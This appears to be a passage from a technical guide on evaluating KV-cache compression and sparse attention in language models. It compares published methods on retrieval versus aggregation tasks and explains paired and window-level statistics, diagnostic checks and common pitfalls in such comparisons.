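Both papers include tests on LongBench-v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

Yang and Li compared several methods on it and on RULER, compressing the text before the model saw the question. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores when each method kept half the cache. The RULER figures are averages over lengths from 16K to 128K.

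| Method | RULER | LongBench-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 81.6 | 26.6 |
| SnapKV | 81.2 | 26.8 |
| CertKV | 81.8 | 26.6 |
| StreamingLLM | 46.4 | 26.4 |

StreamingLLM loses any needle between the start of the text and its recent window, and its RULER score drops by 35 points, but its LongBench-v2 score drops by only 0.2 points. The small drop is most likely a floor effect, because the model scored close to chance even with its full cache. The test also used only the first 32K tokens of each text, so some of the evidence may have been cut. Qwen3-8B did a little better, at 32.6% with its full cache, but across all three models none of the 36 comparisons between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

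Haverbeck and colleagues tested a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, on the benchmark's subset of longest texts and allowed each method about 5% of the cache. Their percentages and standard errors correspond to 108 questions, so the table shows their scores as numbers of correct answers. ScissorHands is an eviction method that keeps tokens that have repeatedly received attention.

| Method | Tokens available during prefill | Tokens available during decoding | Correct out of 108 |
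|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 130,944 | 130,944 | 40 |
| ScissorHands | 130,944 | 6,152 | 38 |
| SnapKV | 130,944 | 6,152 | 37 |
| StreamingLLM | 130,944 | 6,152 | 35 |
| Random sampling | 6,152 | 6,152 | 37 |
| Their clustering method | 6,152 | 6,152 | 40 |

Random sampling tied with SnapKV and came within one question of ScissorHands, even though the published methods had the advantage of using the full cache while reading the prompt and compressing it only afterwards.

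The evidence is limited. Guessing would get 27 questions right. The best and worst methods differ by only five questions, which is about the standard error of each score (4.6 percentage points). The "random" method also kept the first 8 tokens and a window of recent ones, so part of its success may come from the rule it shares with StreamingLLM. The researchers ran each method once, reduced the model's parameters to 4 bits each and switched off step-by-step reasoning.

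The experiment therefore shows that this benchmark can't distinguish random sampling from the published methods, not that random sampling is as good. The published methods' selection rules have not yet been shown to help on this benchmark. Clustering tied exactly with the full cache, but with 108 questions a real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed, so the tie doesn't show that discarding 95% of the tokens is harmless.

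### Adding up first and looking up second

Sparse attention fails differently because it keeps the full cache but limits what each token reads from it. With several layers, information can still travel from every token to the last one. If each token reads 2,048 others, two layers can in principle connect the final token to over four million. In November 2026, Ding proved that being connected to the whole input isn't always enough.

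The proof uses a puzzle called Andreev's function. The input has a table of random bits and several blocks of bits. The solver writes 1 for each block with an odd number of ones and 0 for each block with an even number. These results form an address, and the answer is the table entry at that address. For example, take the table 0, 0, 1, 0 and the blocks (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first block has an odd number of ones and the second an even number, so the address is 10, which is binary for 2. Counting from zero, the answer is entry 2, which is 1.

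The puzzle combines aggregation with retrieval. Changing any bit in a block changes the address, so the solver needs every bit and can't know which table entry matters until it has processed them all. Ding compares this to debugging a large code repository, where a developer has to trace calls across many files to find the faulty function before reading it.

Full attention solves the puzzle perfectly with two layers. The first adds up all the blocks to get the address, and the second looks up the entry. In a sparse model of the same depth, the last token can read only *k* others in the final layer, so it can't collect the whole table and choose an entry afterward. Before the final layer, each token has drawn on too few positions to work out the address. Ding proves that choosing which tokens to read based on their content doesn't remove these limits. For a table of *N* bits and a model with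 *L* layers, accuracy on random inputs stays close to chance (50%) whenever *k* grows more slowly than *N* to the power 1/(*L* − 1).

### What the proof covers

The model in the proof is generous in some ways. It lets the scoring and the calculations inside each layer be arbitrary functions, so the result doesn't depend on the details of DeepSeek's or anyone else's design. It does require the following:

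- Each layer picks tokens by scoring them in pairs, one reader against one candidate, with a fixed number of selectors per layer.
- Each token's internal state holds few bits, growing only as a power of log *N*.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the input grows.
- The answer comes from the last token after a single pass through the model.

The last condition means the theorem doesn't cover models that write out intermediate steps. A reasoning model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and what it writes becomes part of its input. It could work out the address over many steps, write it down, and look up the entry in a later pass. This may still be hard to do correctly over a long input, but Ding's theorem sets no limit on it.

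Real models also exceed the required depth and state size by a wide margin. Ding gives constructions in which sparse attention solves the puzzle perfectly. One works whenever *k* to the power *L* − 1 is at least *N*. With *k* = 2,048, three layers can handle a table of up to about 4.2 million bits, and current models have dozens of layers. Another needs only two layers for a table of about a million bits, if each token's state can hold 2,048 bits. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, which is 32 times as many bits, although a model may not be able to use them all.

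The lower bound also applies only to very large inputs. The constants in the proof are so big that the bound doesn't rule out even a two-layer model reading 2,048 tokens out of two million. Ding explains that proving a similar limit for deeper models with larger *k* would mean solving a long-standing problem in the theory of circuits.

Ding's theorem is about what a sparse model can represent, and it doesn't show that training finds these constructions. Some developers also let several layers reuse the same selection of tokens, which may reduce the useful depth, and others mix in layers of full attention. Ding leaves the effects of both as open problems. The structure of the task is still useful to evaluators, because a test that asks for a lookup whose target depends on a total could reveal a weakness that separate needle and counting tests would both miss.

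### Does this explain why open models trail closed ones?

Ding suggests that sparse attention is part of the reason open-source models are falling behind closed ones. The main evidence is timing. Open-weight developers adopted sparse attention from September 2025, and Ding sees the gap to closed models widening from about mid-2026. A trend fitted to the sparse-attention models puts them roughly six months behind by late 2026. Ding acknowledges that computing power, reinforcement-learning data and training recipes also play a role.

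The gap existed before the change to sparse attention. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. All six developers in Ding's list of adopters are Chinese, so a six-month lag is within that range.

The gap has also widened only slightly in the averages Ding cites. Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind, or 7 points on its capability index. For the period since January 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points. These estimates are uncertain. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a benchmark threshold has often had a lucky score, which can favour closed models if benchmarks include more of them.

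If sparse attention were the main cause, open models should trail most on tasks that combine information from long texts. But they also trail on other kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity tasks may involve long contexts, but a long-text bottleneck is unlikely to affect a test that uses 60 photographs of furniture.

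Individual models don't fit the timing well either. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, which uses sparse attention, matched a score on Artificial Analysis's general index that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. That lag is close to Epoch AI's estimate from before most developers had switched. In August, when Ding's plateau should have been visible, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called the previous two months a breakout period for open models. It named GLM 5.3, which uses this type of sparse attention, and Kimi K3, whose developer adopted it only with the next version.

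The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their architectures, so some of those models may use sparse attention too. If they do, sparse attention couldn't explain the gap between open and closed models. A fairer test would compare open models with and without sparse attention, matched for size and training, on short tasks and on long aggregation tasks. If the models with sparse attention fell behind mainly on the long tasks, sparse attention would be a plausible cause. Ding's paper contains no such comparison, so the theorem and the gap remain separate findings.

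## Design a comparison that shows whether an advantage carries over

Suppose a memory-saving method lowers a model's score on retrieval questions by one point. To find out whether the loss is as small on aggregation questions, an evaluator has to measure both losses in the same experiment.

### What to vary and what to keep the same

The experiment uses one model and gives every method the same prompts. It varies the method, the memory budget, the input length and the task:

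| Factor | Example values |
|---|---|
| Method | SnapKV, a query-agnostic eviction method, quantization, two simple controls |
| Memory budget | Three sizes in bytes |
| Input length | 16K, 32K and 64K tokens |
| Task | One from each scaling class |

The evaluator pairs each compressed run with the full-cache baseline's answer to the same question. With 400 questions per task at each length, this example has 3,600 questions, so testing five methods at three budgets takes 54,000 compressed runs. This can be cheap with small models, though longer inputs cost more. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, report 185,700 runs on one rented graphics card for about $15, mostly with inputs of around 8K tokens.

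An evaluator can use one list for both retrieval and aggregation questions. With an OOLONG-style list, the evaluator can ask for the date of one quoted item and for the number of items with a certain label. The text is the same for both questions, as is the compressed cache if the method is query-agnostic, so any difference in loss has to come from the questions.

For the quadratic class, the list could contain room bookings, exactly two of which overlap. A model has to check every booking against the others, but its answer is only two booking numbers, which avoids the very long answers that make OOLONG-Pairs hard to interpret.

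The evaluator should pick lengths at which the baseline does well but not perfectly, because losses are hard to see against a weak baseline. The test should also supply the question at the same point as the product does, either before or after compression. Luo and colleagues compared published methods with the best of three simple controls. SnapKV beat that control by 13 points on average when the question was in the prompt during compression, and fell 7 points short of it when the question came afterwards.

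### Test the test before trusting it

Some answers change between runs even when the cache is left alone. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B twice on each of 40 hard maths and programming problems at a typical randomness setting. The two runs were both right or both wrong on only 31 of them. An evaluator with only one baseline run would blame compression for some of these changes. Running the full-cache baseline twice shows how many regressions to expect by chance.

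Another useful check is to run the compression software with nothing removed, because the result should match the baseline. Luo and colleagues found a case where this check would fail. H2O needs a different attention implementation from the other methods they tested. Switching an uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B to that implementation lowered its score from 89.7% to 61.1%, even though the two implementations are mathematically equivalent. They attribute the drop to rounding differences that change an early token, after which the rest of the answer diverges. They withdrew their ranking of H2O because switching implementations lowered the score by more than H2O's measured deficit.

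Finally, the experiment needs a setting known to do damage. If the test can't detect that damage, finding no loss from another method means little. Kaplan included two versions of early exit, which skips some of a model's layers, after measuring their losses in earlier work. The test detected both losses, though they were about twice as large as Kaplan had predicted.

### Match budgets in bytes

Qiu and colleagues tested each of their eight methods at light, middle and aggressive settings. The table shows the size of a Llama-3.1-8B cache at 64K tokens under the middle setting, which is 50% for most methods. The full cache takes 8.59 GB. The first three sizes assume that the software frees everything the method drops.

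| Method | What it keeps at the middle setting | Cache size |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | Half the tokens | 4.29 GB |
| ThinK | Half the key channels and all the values | 6.44 GB |
| 4-bit quantization | Every token, less precisely | 2.15 GB, plus scaling data |
| AdaKV in the kvpress library | Half the tokens on average, chosen separately for each head | 8.59 GB |

AdaKV saves no memory here because kvpress, Nvidia's library of compression methods, stores each layer's cache as one block with equal room for every head (Shi and Gu, 2026, *Trust the Mass*). If heads keep different numbers of tokens, kvpress hides the unwanted entries from the model but leaves them in memory. Five of the 14 kvpress methods that Shi and Gu tested, including KVzip, kept the full cache in memory in every run.

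The extra memory can also improve scores. Shi and Gu's own method, ContourKV, ranks tokens the same way as KVzip. When heads could exceed their nominal budget, ContourKV kept between 3.5% and 84% of the cache. Holding every head to the budget lowered its scores by 14 to 62 points on average, depending on the benchmark and the budget.

ThinK prunes only key channels, which means it can't reach the smaller budgets. The values make up half the cache, so ThinK would still use more than 50% of the full cache's memory even if it dropped nearly all the key channels. An evaluator should leave those cells of the experiment empty rather than substitute a larger budget.

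Quantization allows only a few cache sizes, while eviction can keep any number of tokens, so it is easiest to set the budgets to the sizes of the quantized caches. Suppose a 4-bit cache also stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 numbers. This adds half a bit per number, so the cache takes 28% of its original size instead of 25%. An eviction method with the same budget can keep 18,432 of 65,536 tokens instead of 16,384.

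*QEvict* (Garg, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a full list of what to count toward the budget: entries at full precision, compressed entries, scales and offsets, token positions, and any records the method needs to manage the cache. It excludes temporary working memory, which it reports separately as peak memory.

### Compare with random sampling and truncation

Elaborate methods should beat simple ones that need almost no computation. One control deletes random lines until the text fits the budget, and the other keeps only the start and end. An evaluator can apply both before the model reads the text, without special software. The prompt should include the original number of lines and a note that some are missing, so that the model can scale up its counts.

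Luo and colleagues used three controls that work on the cache itself: random eviction, a rule based on the size of each key, and StreamingLLM's truncation rule, which keeps the start and a recent window. Across 36 combinations of model, task type and budget, StreamingLLM's rule was the strongest control in 27, the key-size rule in 8 and random eviction in 1. Truncation is therefore harder to beat than random eviction, at least on RULER, although random sampling does well in worst-case theory when the question is unknown.

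Controls can also reveal that a task is too easy. Garg and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on RULER at 32K tokens and limited each eviction method to 20% of the cache. On the frequent-words task, StreamingLLM scored 93.4, compared with 94.1 for the full cache. On the common-words task, it scored 0.04, compared with 45.2 for the full cache. The frequent-words task appears to test aggregation, but a method that discards most of the text can pass it, so a high score is poor evidence that a method handles aggregation.

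### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator asks 400 retrieval questions and 400 aggregation questions, each with its own text. A gain is a question that the baseline got wrong and the compressed version got right.

| | Retrieval | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline correct | 392 (98%) | 240 (60%) |
| Regressions | 8 | 120 |
| Gains | 4 | 20 |
| Compressed version correct | 388 (97%) | 140 (35%) |
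| Drop | 1 point | 25 points |
| Share of correct answers lost | 2% | 50% |

The drops differ by 24 points. To see how much of this could be chance, let *b* be the number of regressions, *c* the number of gains and *n* the number of questions. The drop is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

This gives 0.86 points for retrieval and 2.68 for aggregation. The standard error of the difference between the drops is √(0.86² + 2.68²) = 2.82 points, so the 95% interval is 24 ± 5.5, or about 18.5 to 29.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so the small drop on retrieval doesn't carry over to aggregation.

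The last row of the table also shows this. If the method had made 2% of the correct answers wrong on both tasks, it would have caused about 5 aggregation regressions instead of 120. Both measures are worth reporting because a low baseline score limits the drop in points but not the share of correct answers lost.

The formula uses the paired design, since questions with the same result in both versions add nothing to *b* or *c*. If the evaluator had only the two aggregation percentages, the standard error of the drop would be 3.4 points instead of 2.7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that pairing helps when the same questions are hard in both versions, because it removes the shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, where the standard error of a difference is about 6 points without pairing, 4 with it,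 and 1 to 2 when the evaluator also averages several predictions per question.

Evaluators comparing many methods can start with a single test of whether any of them differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents such a test, which extends the paired comparison to several models and gives the same result as the ordinary paired test when there are only two.

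### A pooled average hides the loss

Pooling all 800 questions in the example gives 79% for the baseline and 66% for the compressed version, a 13-point drop that differs from the drop on either task. A benchmark with more retrieval tasks would make the compressed version look better. With 12 tasks like the retrieval task and one like the aggregation task, the average would fall only from 95.1% to 92.2%.

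In Garg and colleagues' results, for example, a method called Layer-DefensiveKV averaged 86.4 over RULER's 13 tasks, compared with 90.0 for the full cache. Its scores on the eight needle tasks were all within a point of the full cache's, but its common-words score fell from 45.2 to 17.9, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the average. Someone who saw only the averages might expect a 3.6-point loss in a product that has to count things, but the score on the most similar task in the benchmark fell by 27 points.

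### Resample whole windows

The interval of 18.5 to 29.5 points assumes that the questions are independent, but those in OOLONG are not, because Bertsch and colleagues ask 25 questions about each of 16 lists, or windows, at every length.

Suppose the net loss of 100 answers in the example all comes from 8 of 16 windows, each of which loses half of its answers, while the other 8 lose none. The standard error has to come from the differences between windows. If *D*<sub>w</sub> is the drop in window *w*, *D̄* is the average drop and *W* is the number of windows, then

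$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_w (D_w - \bar{D})^2}{W(W-1)}}$$

This gives 6.5 points instead of 2.7, and the interval for the difference between the tasks widens to about 11 to 37 points. A difference of 24 points is still clearly above zero, but one of 10 would not be.

Resampling gives a similar answer without a formula:

1. Draw 16 windows at random from the original 16, allowing repeats.
2. For each window drawn, take all 25 questions with their full-cache and compressed answers.
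3. Compute the drop.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the retrieval and aggregation questions use the same lists, each resampling round should use the same draw of windows for both tasks. Drawing separately within each of OOLONG's eight test datasets would give about half the true variance, because each dataset has only two windows. Even with all sixteen windows pooled, the range will tend to be slightly too narrow, because sixteen is a small number to resample.

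The size of this correction varies between benchmarks. Miller found that allowing for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 588 passages, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

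Repeating the same questions reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add windows. With the spread in this example, narrowing the interval for the aggregation drop to ±5 points would take about 100 lists.

### How KVDiagnosis finds out what went wrong

A comparison like this shows how many answers a method breaks, but not why. Qiu and colleagues built KVDiagnosis to show both. They gave Qwen3-8B 2,600 prompts: 1,100 RULER questions at 8K tokens, 1,100 at 16K, and 400 questions about real documents. They tested eight compression methods at three settings each, except ThinK, which doesn't support the harshest setting. The resulting 23 combinations produced 59,800 compressed runs.

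They ran the full-cache baseline and all 23 combinations on every prompt before picking out the regressions separately for each combination, so one method's failures did not affect which questions another was tested on. They found 12,520 regressions, or 26% of the runs in which the baseline had been right.

To look for signs of what had changed in each regression, they checked how much of the evidence for the answer was still in the cache, using RULER's record of where that evidence is. For each layer and head, they counted an evidence passage as covered if at least half of its tokens survived. They also fed the model the correct answer and measured the probability it assigned to each token with the full cache and with the compressed cache. In the table, a "sharp" fall in likelihood means that the probability of the correct tokens fell, on average, to 37% or less of its value with the full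 cache.

| Sign | Regressions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under half of the evidence covered | 5,047 | 40.3% |
| Between half and 90% covered | 2,866 | 22.9% |
| Every token kept, but a sharp fall in likelihood | 2,126 | 17.0% |
| At least 90% covered, but a sharp fall in likelihood | 19 | 0.2% |
| Evidence kept, but with less than half its usual attention | 104 | 0.8% |
| Evidence kept and likelihood almost unchanged | 405 | 3.2% |
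| More than one of these signs | 1,556 | 12.4% |
| None of these signs | 397 | 3.2% |

Lost evidence is the most common sign, at 63.2% across the first two rows. The third row covers ThinK and quantization, which keep every token but can damage a token's entry.

These shares depend on which methods Qiu and colleagues included, and a different set could change the main cause. StreamingLLM alone accounts for about 27% of the regressions. ThinK at its 50% setting and 2-bit quantization account for another 31%, and both are so destructive that few people would use them with this model.

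Lost evidence also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues compared failures with runs in which the compressed model stayed correct, and the failure had lower coverage about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Coverage is a useful clue, but it doesn't prove what caused a particular failure.

They did test one cause directly. Of the 104 cases in which the evidence survived but received too little attention, 96 failed again when rerun. In those 96, they multiplied the weight of the surviving evidence tokens by four before attention normalizes the weights to sum to one, which repaired 28 answers (29.2%). As a control, boosting the same number of non-evidence tokens repaired 6 (6.3%). Boosting the evidence broke only 3 of 92 answers that had been correct.

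The sham treatment matters because any disturbance might correct a few wrong answers. The difference between the two repair rates shows that weak attention to the evidence caused some of these failures, but the test covers less than 1% of all regressions. A similar test for the largest group would put the deleted evidence back into the cache and check whether the right answer returned.

The 16K limit and the choice of tasks make KVDiagnosis a weak test of aggregation. The table covers the 968 RULER questions at 8K that the baseline answered correctly. The last column shows the regressions on each task divided by the number of compressed runs.

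| Task | Questions | Runs that regressed |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | 300 | 19% |
| Needle among similar ones | 300 | 26% |
| Variable tracking | 100 | 28% |
| Several values for one key | 95 | 31% |
| Frequent words | 62 | 32% |
| Several needles at once | 39 | 35% |
| Common words | 72 | 47% |
| All tasks | 968 | 27% |

Only 134 of these questions are about word frequencies, and 62 of those are from the frequent-words task, which can be solved from a sample. The other 72 need memory that grows with the list, though none of the tasks is quadratic. These 72 regressed more than twice as often as single-needle questions. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a ten-word answer has more chances to contain an error than a single number. Still, the overall regression rate of 27% mostly reflects retrieval, so it probably understates the risk for a product that has to count.

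Qiu and colleagues' procedure is more reusable than their percentages. An evaluator can keep it and replace the questions with OOLONG-style lists, where the builder also knows which lines each answer needs. When Qiu and colleagues repeated their analysis on two other models, evidence coverage fell in a similar way on all three. But quantization damage differed a lot, with a large average fall in likelihood on Qwen3-8B's failures and almost none on Mistral-Small-24B's. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the whole experiment for each model a company plans to use.

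### Ways a comparison can mislead

Developers often adjust a method's settings, such as the size of its recent window, until it scores well. If they do this on the test questions, the score partly reflects luck and may be lower on new questions. Bertsch and colleagues set aside two of OOLONG's ten datasets for development and tested on the other eight. Kaplan went further and recorded a prediction for every method before generating any output, so readers can see which results differed from the predictions.

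Testing at a single length can hide a loss that appears only at longer lengths, since a longer list gives a method more chances to lose a line that the answer needs. The nominal length can also be wrong. Luo and colleagues found that RULER's "8192-token" prompts come to as many as 10,600 tokens for Gemma 2, more than the model can take. Without compression, Gemma 2 scored zero on 7 of the 13 tasks.

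Dropping failed runs distorts the result because they aren't a random sample. Long inputs and methods that use a lot of memory are the most likely to run out of it, so the remaining questions are easier. An early version of the study by Luo and colleagues had 331 missing runs of this kind and covered fewer methods. Whether the published methods beat the simple controls seemed to depend on the model. After Luo and colleagues completed the missing runs and added the other methods, most of the differences between models disappeared, and they retracted the finding. An evaluator should count the expected runs in every cell and report crashes separately from wrong answers.

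It is unfair to compare two methods only on the questions that one of them fails. Suppose two methods each break 50 of 400 answers, with 27 in common. On the first method's 50 failures, it scores 0 and the second method scores 46%, although they are equally good overall. This amount of overlap is realistic. SnapKV and TOVA, two eviction methods with nearly equal average scores in KVDiagnosis, shared 38% or less of their combined failures in 11 of 12 comparisons. A fair comparison uses every question, and the failures that two methods share are useful only for studying why both went wrong.

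Picking the best method from a larger group also creates an advantage. Luo and colleagues first compared the best of six published methods with the best of three controls, and the published methods won in 34 of 36 cases. When they matched the group sizes by using sets of three published methods, the number of wins fell to 29.

Finally, the software may not run the method it is supposed to run. Qiu and colleagues tested a ninth method, PyramidKV, and found that its outputs were identical to SnapKV's in all 7,800 pairs of runs. Their code had bypassed the step that gives each layer its own budget, which distinguishes PyramidKV from SnapKV, so they left its results out. Identical outputs from two methods are a reason to check the code before concluding that the methods work equally well.

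## What published tests of cache compression show

Most teams choose a compression method from published scores rather than running an experiment of that size. Several studies from 2026 report scores for each task, and they show that methods that do well on retrieval often don't do well when the answer depends on much of the input. Some of the averages that developers highlight depend on a single task.

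### Arithmetic suffers more than general knowledge

In *Semantic Integrity Matters*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduce KVFundaBench, which tests compression on ordinary benchmarks instead of long documents. They ran five eviction methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept between 90% and 10% of the cache. The table gives the average score of the five methods.

| Task | Full cache | 40% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept |
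|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.5 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 51.2 | 50.9 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 79.5 | 77.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 |

All four tasks held up at 40%. At 10%, arithmetic lost 28 points, and three of the five methods scored below 50.

The knowledge results are weaker evidence than they look. On CommonsenseQA, all five methods scored 77.48%, the same as the full cache, at every budget from 90% down to 30%. Five methods that keep different tokens are unlikely to agree so closely over 1,221 questions unless the compressed cache hardly affects the answers. This may be because many eviction methods start only after prefill, so the first answer token comes from the full cache, and that token can be the entire answer to a multiple-choice question. Compressing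 the text before adding the question avoids this problem.

The arithmetic prompts contain eight worked examples, which raise the model's score from 29.0 to 79.5. On MMLU, examples raise the score only from 62.6 to 68.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that tasks that gain more from examples lose more from compression.

### Why shorter prompts lost more

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of worked examples. Fifty examples take up more than 4,000 tokens, and one takes up a small fraction of that.

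| Worked examples | Full cache | 30% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 50.2 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 69.6 | 52.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 70.3 | 63.9 | 40.9 |
| 8 | 79.5 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 51.4 |
| 50 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 77.1 | 68.7 |

Compression hurt performance most on the shortest prompts, so length alone doesn't determine how much damage it does. Liu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a model given many examples can lose parts of some of them with less harm.

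Redundancy can't be the whole explanation. With one example and 10% of the cache, the model scored 4.5, far below the 29.0 it gets with no examples, so losing the example alone wouldn't explain the drop. The methods probably deleted parts of the question too, although a garbled example could also mislead the model. A percentage budget leaves very few tokens of a short prompt, so an evaluator should report the number of tokens kept as well as the percentage.

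Liu and colleagues call tasks like GSM8K with worked examples high-density reasoning because nearly every token of an example matters. The information the task needs hardly grows with the prompt, though. With a full cache, the model scores 76.0 with four examples and 82.4 with fifty, so removing 46 of the 50 examples lowers the score by about six points. GSM8K with examples is therefore a constant task with dense evidence, unlike counting the items in a list.

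ShotKV, the paper's own method, keeps or deletes each worked example as a whole. With 50 examples and 10% of the cache, it scored 80.4, compared with 51.3 for keeping whole examples at random. But a prompt written with only four or six examples scores 76 to 77 without compression, so ShotKV's lead over that simpler alternative is about 4 points instead of 29. The random control may have done badly because, if it chose examples separately in each layer as ShotKV does, no example would have survived in every layer.

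### How far arithmetic differs from retrieval

Liu and colleagues compared arithmetic with retrieval by testing two compression methods, ChunkKV and H2O, at the same cache budgets on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and LongBench, a set of tasks on long documents. With 10% of the cache kept, ChunkKV, which keeps runs of neighbouring tokens, lost 1.0 point on LongBench and 13.8 on GSM8K. H2O lost 4.4 points on LongBench and 34.4 on GSM8K.

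The paper labels the GSM8K prompts in this comparison as many-shot, but the scores match the results with eight examples. With 50 examples, ChunkKV lost 3.0 points and H2O lost 31.1. H2O therefore hurts arithmetic much more than retrieval, while the gap under ChunkKV depends on the number of examples in the prompt.

The type of model matters too. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason at length lost 11 points at 10%, falling from 69.4 to 58.4, while the ordinary version lost 28. Liu and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes a model more fragile, based on a comparison with the untuned Llama. But the untuned model's arithmetic scores are identical to the code scores in the first table, for every method and budget. They are also multiples of 1/164, which fits the 164 problems in HumanEval, the code test, but not the 1,319 in GSM8K, the arithmetic test. The code results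 were probably mislabeled as arithmetic, so they provide no evidence about untuned models.

Compression also lowered scores on long answers. On a test that requires writing about 4,000 tokens of arithmetic, the model scored 46.0 with the full cache. With three methods that keep evicting cache entries as the model writes, it scored between 32.7 and 39.5 with 40% of the cache and between 6.3 and 16.7 with 25%. These methods can delete the model's own earlier working. A model that labels a long list line by line before counting could lose its labels in the same way.

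### The best method for needles can be among the worst for lists

In *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place*, Tian, Liu and Wang (2026) tested nine compression methods on a retrieval task and an aggregation task from RULER. Their own method, GraceKV, divides the text into short stretches and can represent each with one averaged entry. It then uses the rest of its budget to split the averages that matter most for the question into finer ones.

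The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the smallest budget, 512 tokens. CaM merges the entries it would otherwise delete into those it keeps. D2O is an eviction method that adapts to each layer.

| Method | Aggregation | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| D2O | 84.3 | 0.3 |
| CaM | 84.0 | 0.5 |
| H2O | 80.3 | 1.3 |
| GraceKV | 75.0 | 95.3 |
| ChunkKV | 66.7 | 92.0 |
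| PyramidKV | 53.7 | 94.3 |
| SnapKV | 53.0 | 95.0 |
| StreamingLLM | 49.3 | 2.8 |

Testing a compression method only on retrieval or only on aggregation can miss a large loss on the other task. SnapKV gained 1.5 points on retrieval but lost 36 on aggregation, while CaM lost 5 points on aggregation and failed almost completely on retrieval. StreamingLLM did badly on both.

Whether a method uses the question to choose tokens fits the results better than whether it merges them. SnapKV, PyramidKV and GraceKV score tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt, where the question is. This helps these methods keep the relevant sentence, but it is little help when the answer depends on the whole list. Tian and colleagues attribute the pattern to merging, which keeps a little of everything but blurs individual facts. That doesn't explain why H2O and D2O, which they classify as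 eviction methods, behave like CaM.

The size of the reversal depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-14B at the same budget, SnapKV scored 81.3 on aggregation and CaM scored 94.0, a gap of about 13 points instead of 31.

The aggregation test may also be easy. All the scores are multiples of a third of a point, which fits 100 texts with three answers each, the format of RULER's frequent-words task. If the test is that task, a model could solve it from a sample of the text, so a high score doesn't show that a model could count exactly with CaM or D2O.

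GraceKV came first in 25 of 32 settings on Qwen2.5-7B. These were 21 LongBench settings and all 4 RULER retrieval settings. In the 4 aggregation settings, it came third once and fourth three times.

### When every line looks like the target

Many products compress a document before anyone asks about it. For this case, *TaskPress* (Park and Hwang, 2026) adds a short description of the expected task after the text, such as an instruction to track evidence and alibis in a detective story. It keeps the tokens that the description attends to and then deletes the description. The cache can then serve many questions of that kind.

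Expected Attention estimates which tokens future questions are likely to attend to. It was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RULER texts of 16K tokens. None of the methods saw the question when compressing the cache, so SnapKV had to score tokens by their attention from the end of the text. The table shows results after each method deleted 75% of the cache.

| Task | Full cache | SnapKV | Expected Attention | KVzip | TaskPress |
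|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 88.1 | 20.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 71.1 |
| Frequent words | 91.7 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Several needles at once | 99.1 | 34.6 | 24.0 | 76.4 | 98.6 |
| Needle among needles | 100 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 82.4 | 10.6 |
| Needle among needles, harder version | 99.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 93.5 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 62.2 | 68.4 |

TaskPress scored best on average and on both aggregation tasks, but it failed almost completely when the text consisted of sentences like the one the question asked for. Park and Hwang explain that the description's attention spreads over all the similar sentences, so each gets too little to stand out from the background. They argue that such dense text rarely occurs in real workloads.

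That may be true of novels and reports, but invoices, server logs, staff directories and spreadsheets consist of similar lines. The staff-directory problem from Haverbeck and colleagues' theorem applies to them, since nothing in a line shows whether someone will ask about it. TaskPress may have done well on common words because a task description can include an instruction to look for repeated words, but it can't specify which of a thousand similar lines will matter.

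KVzip had the opposite strengths, scoring 82.4 on the easier needle-among-needles task and 23.5 on the common-words task. In these results, needle scores did not predict word-counting scores, or vice versa.

SnapKV lost 13 points on the frequent-words task and 68 on the common-words task. The two tasks also gave different results in Garg and colleagues' tests.

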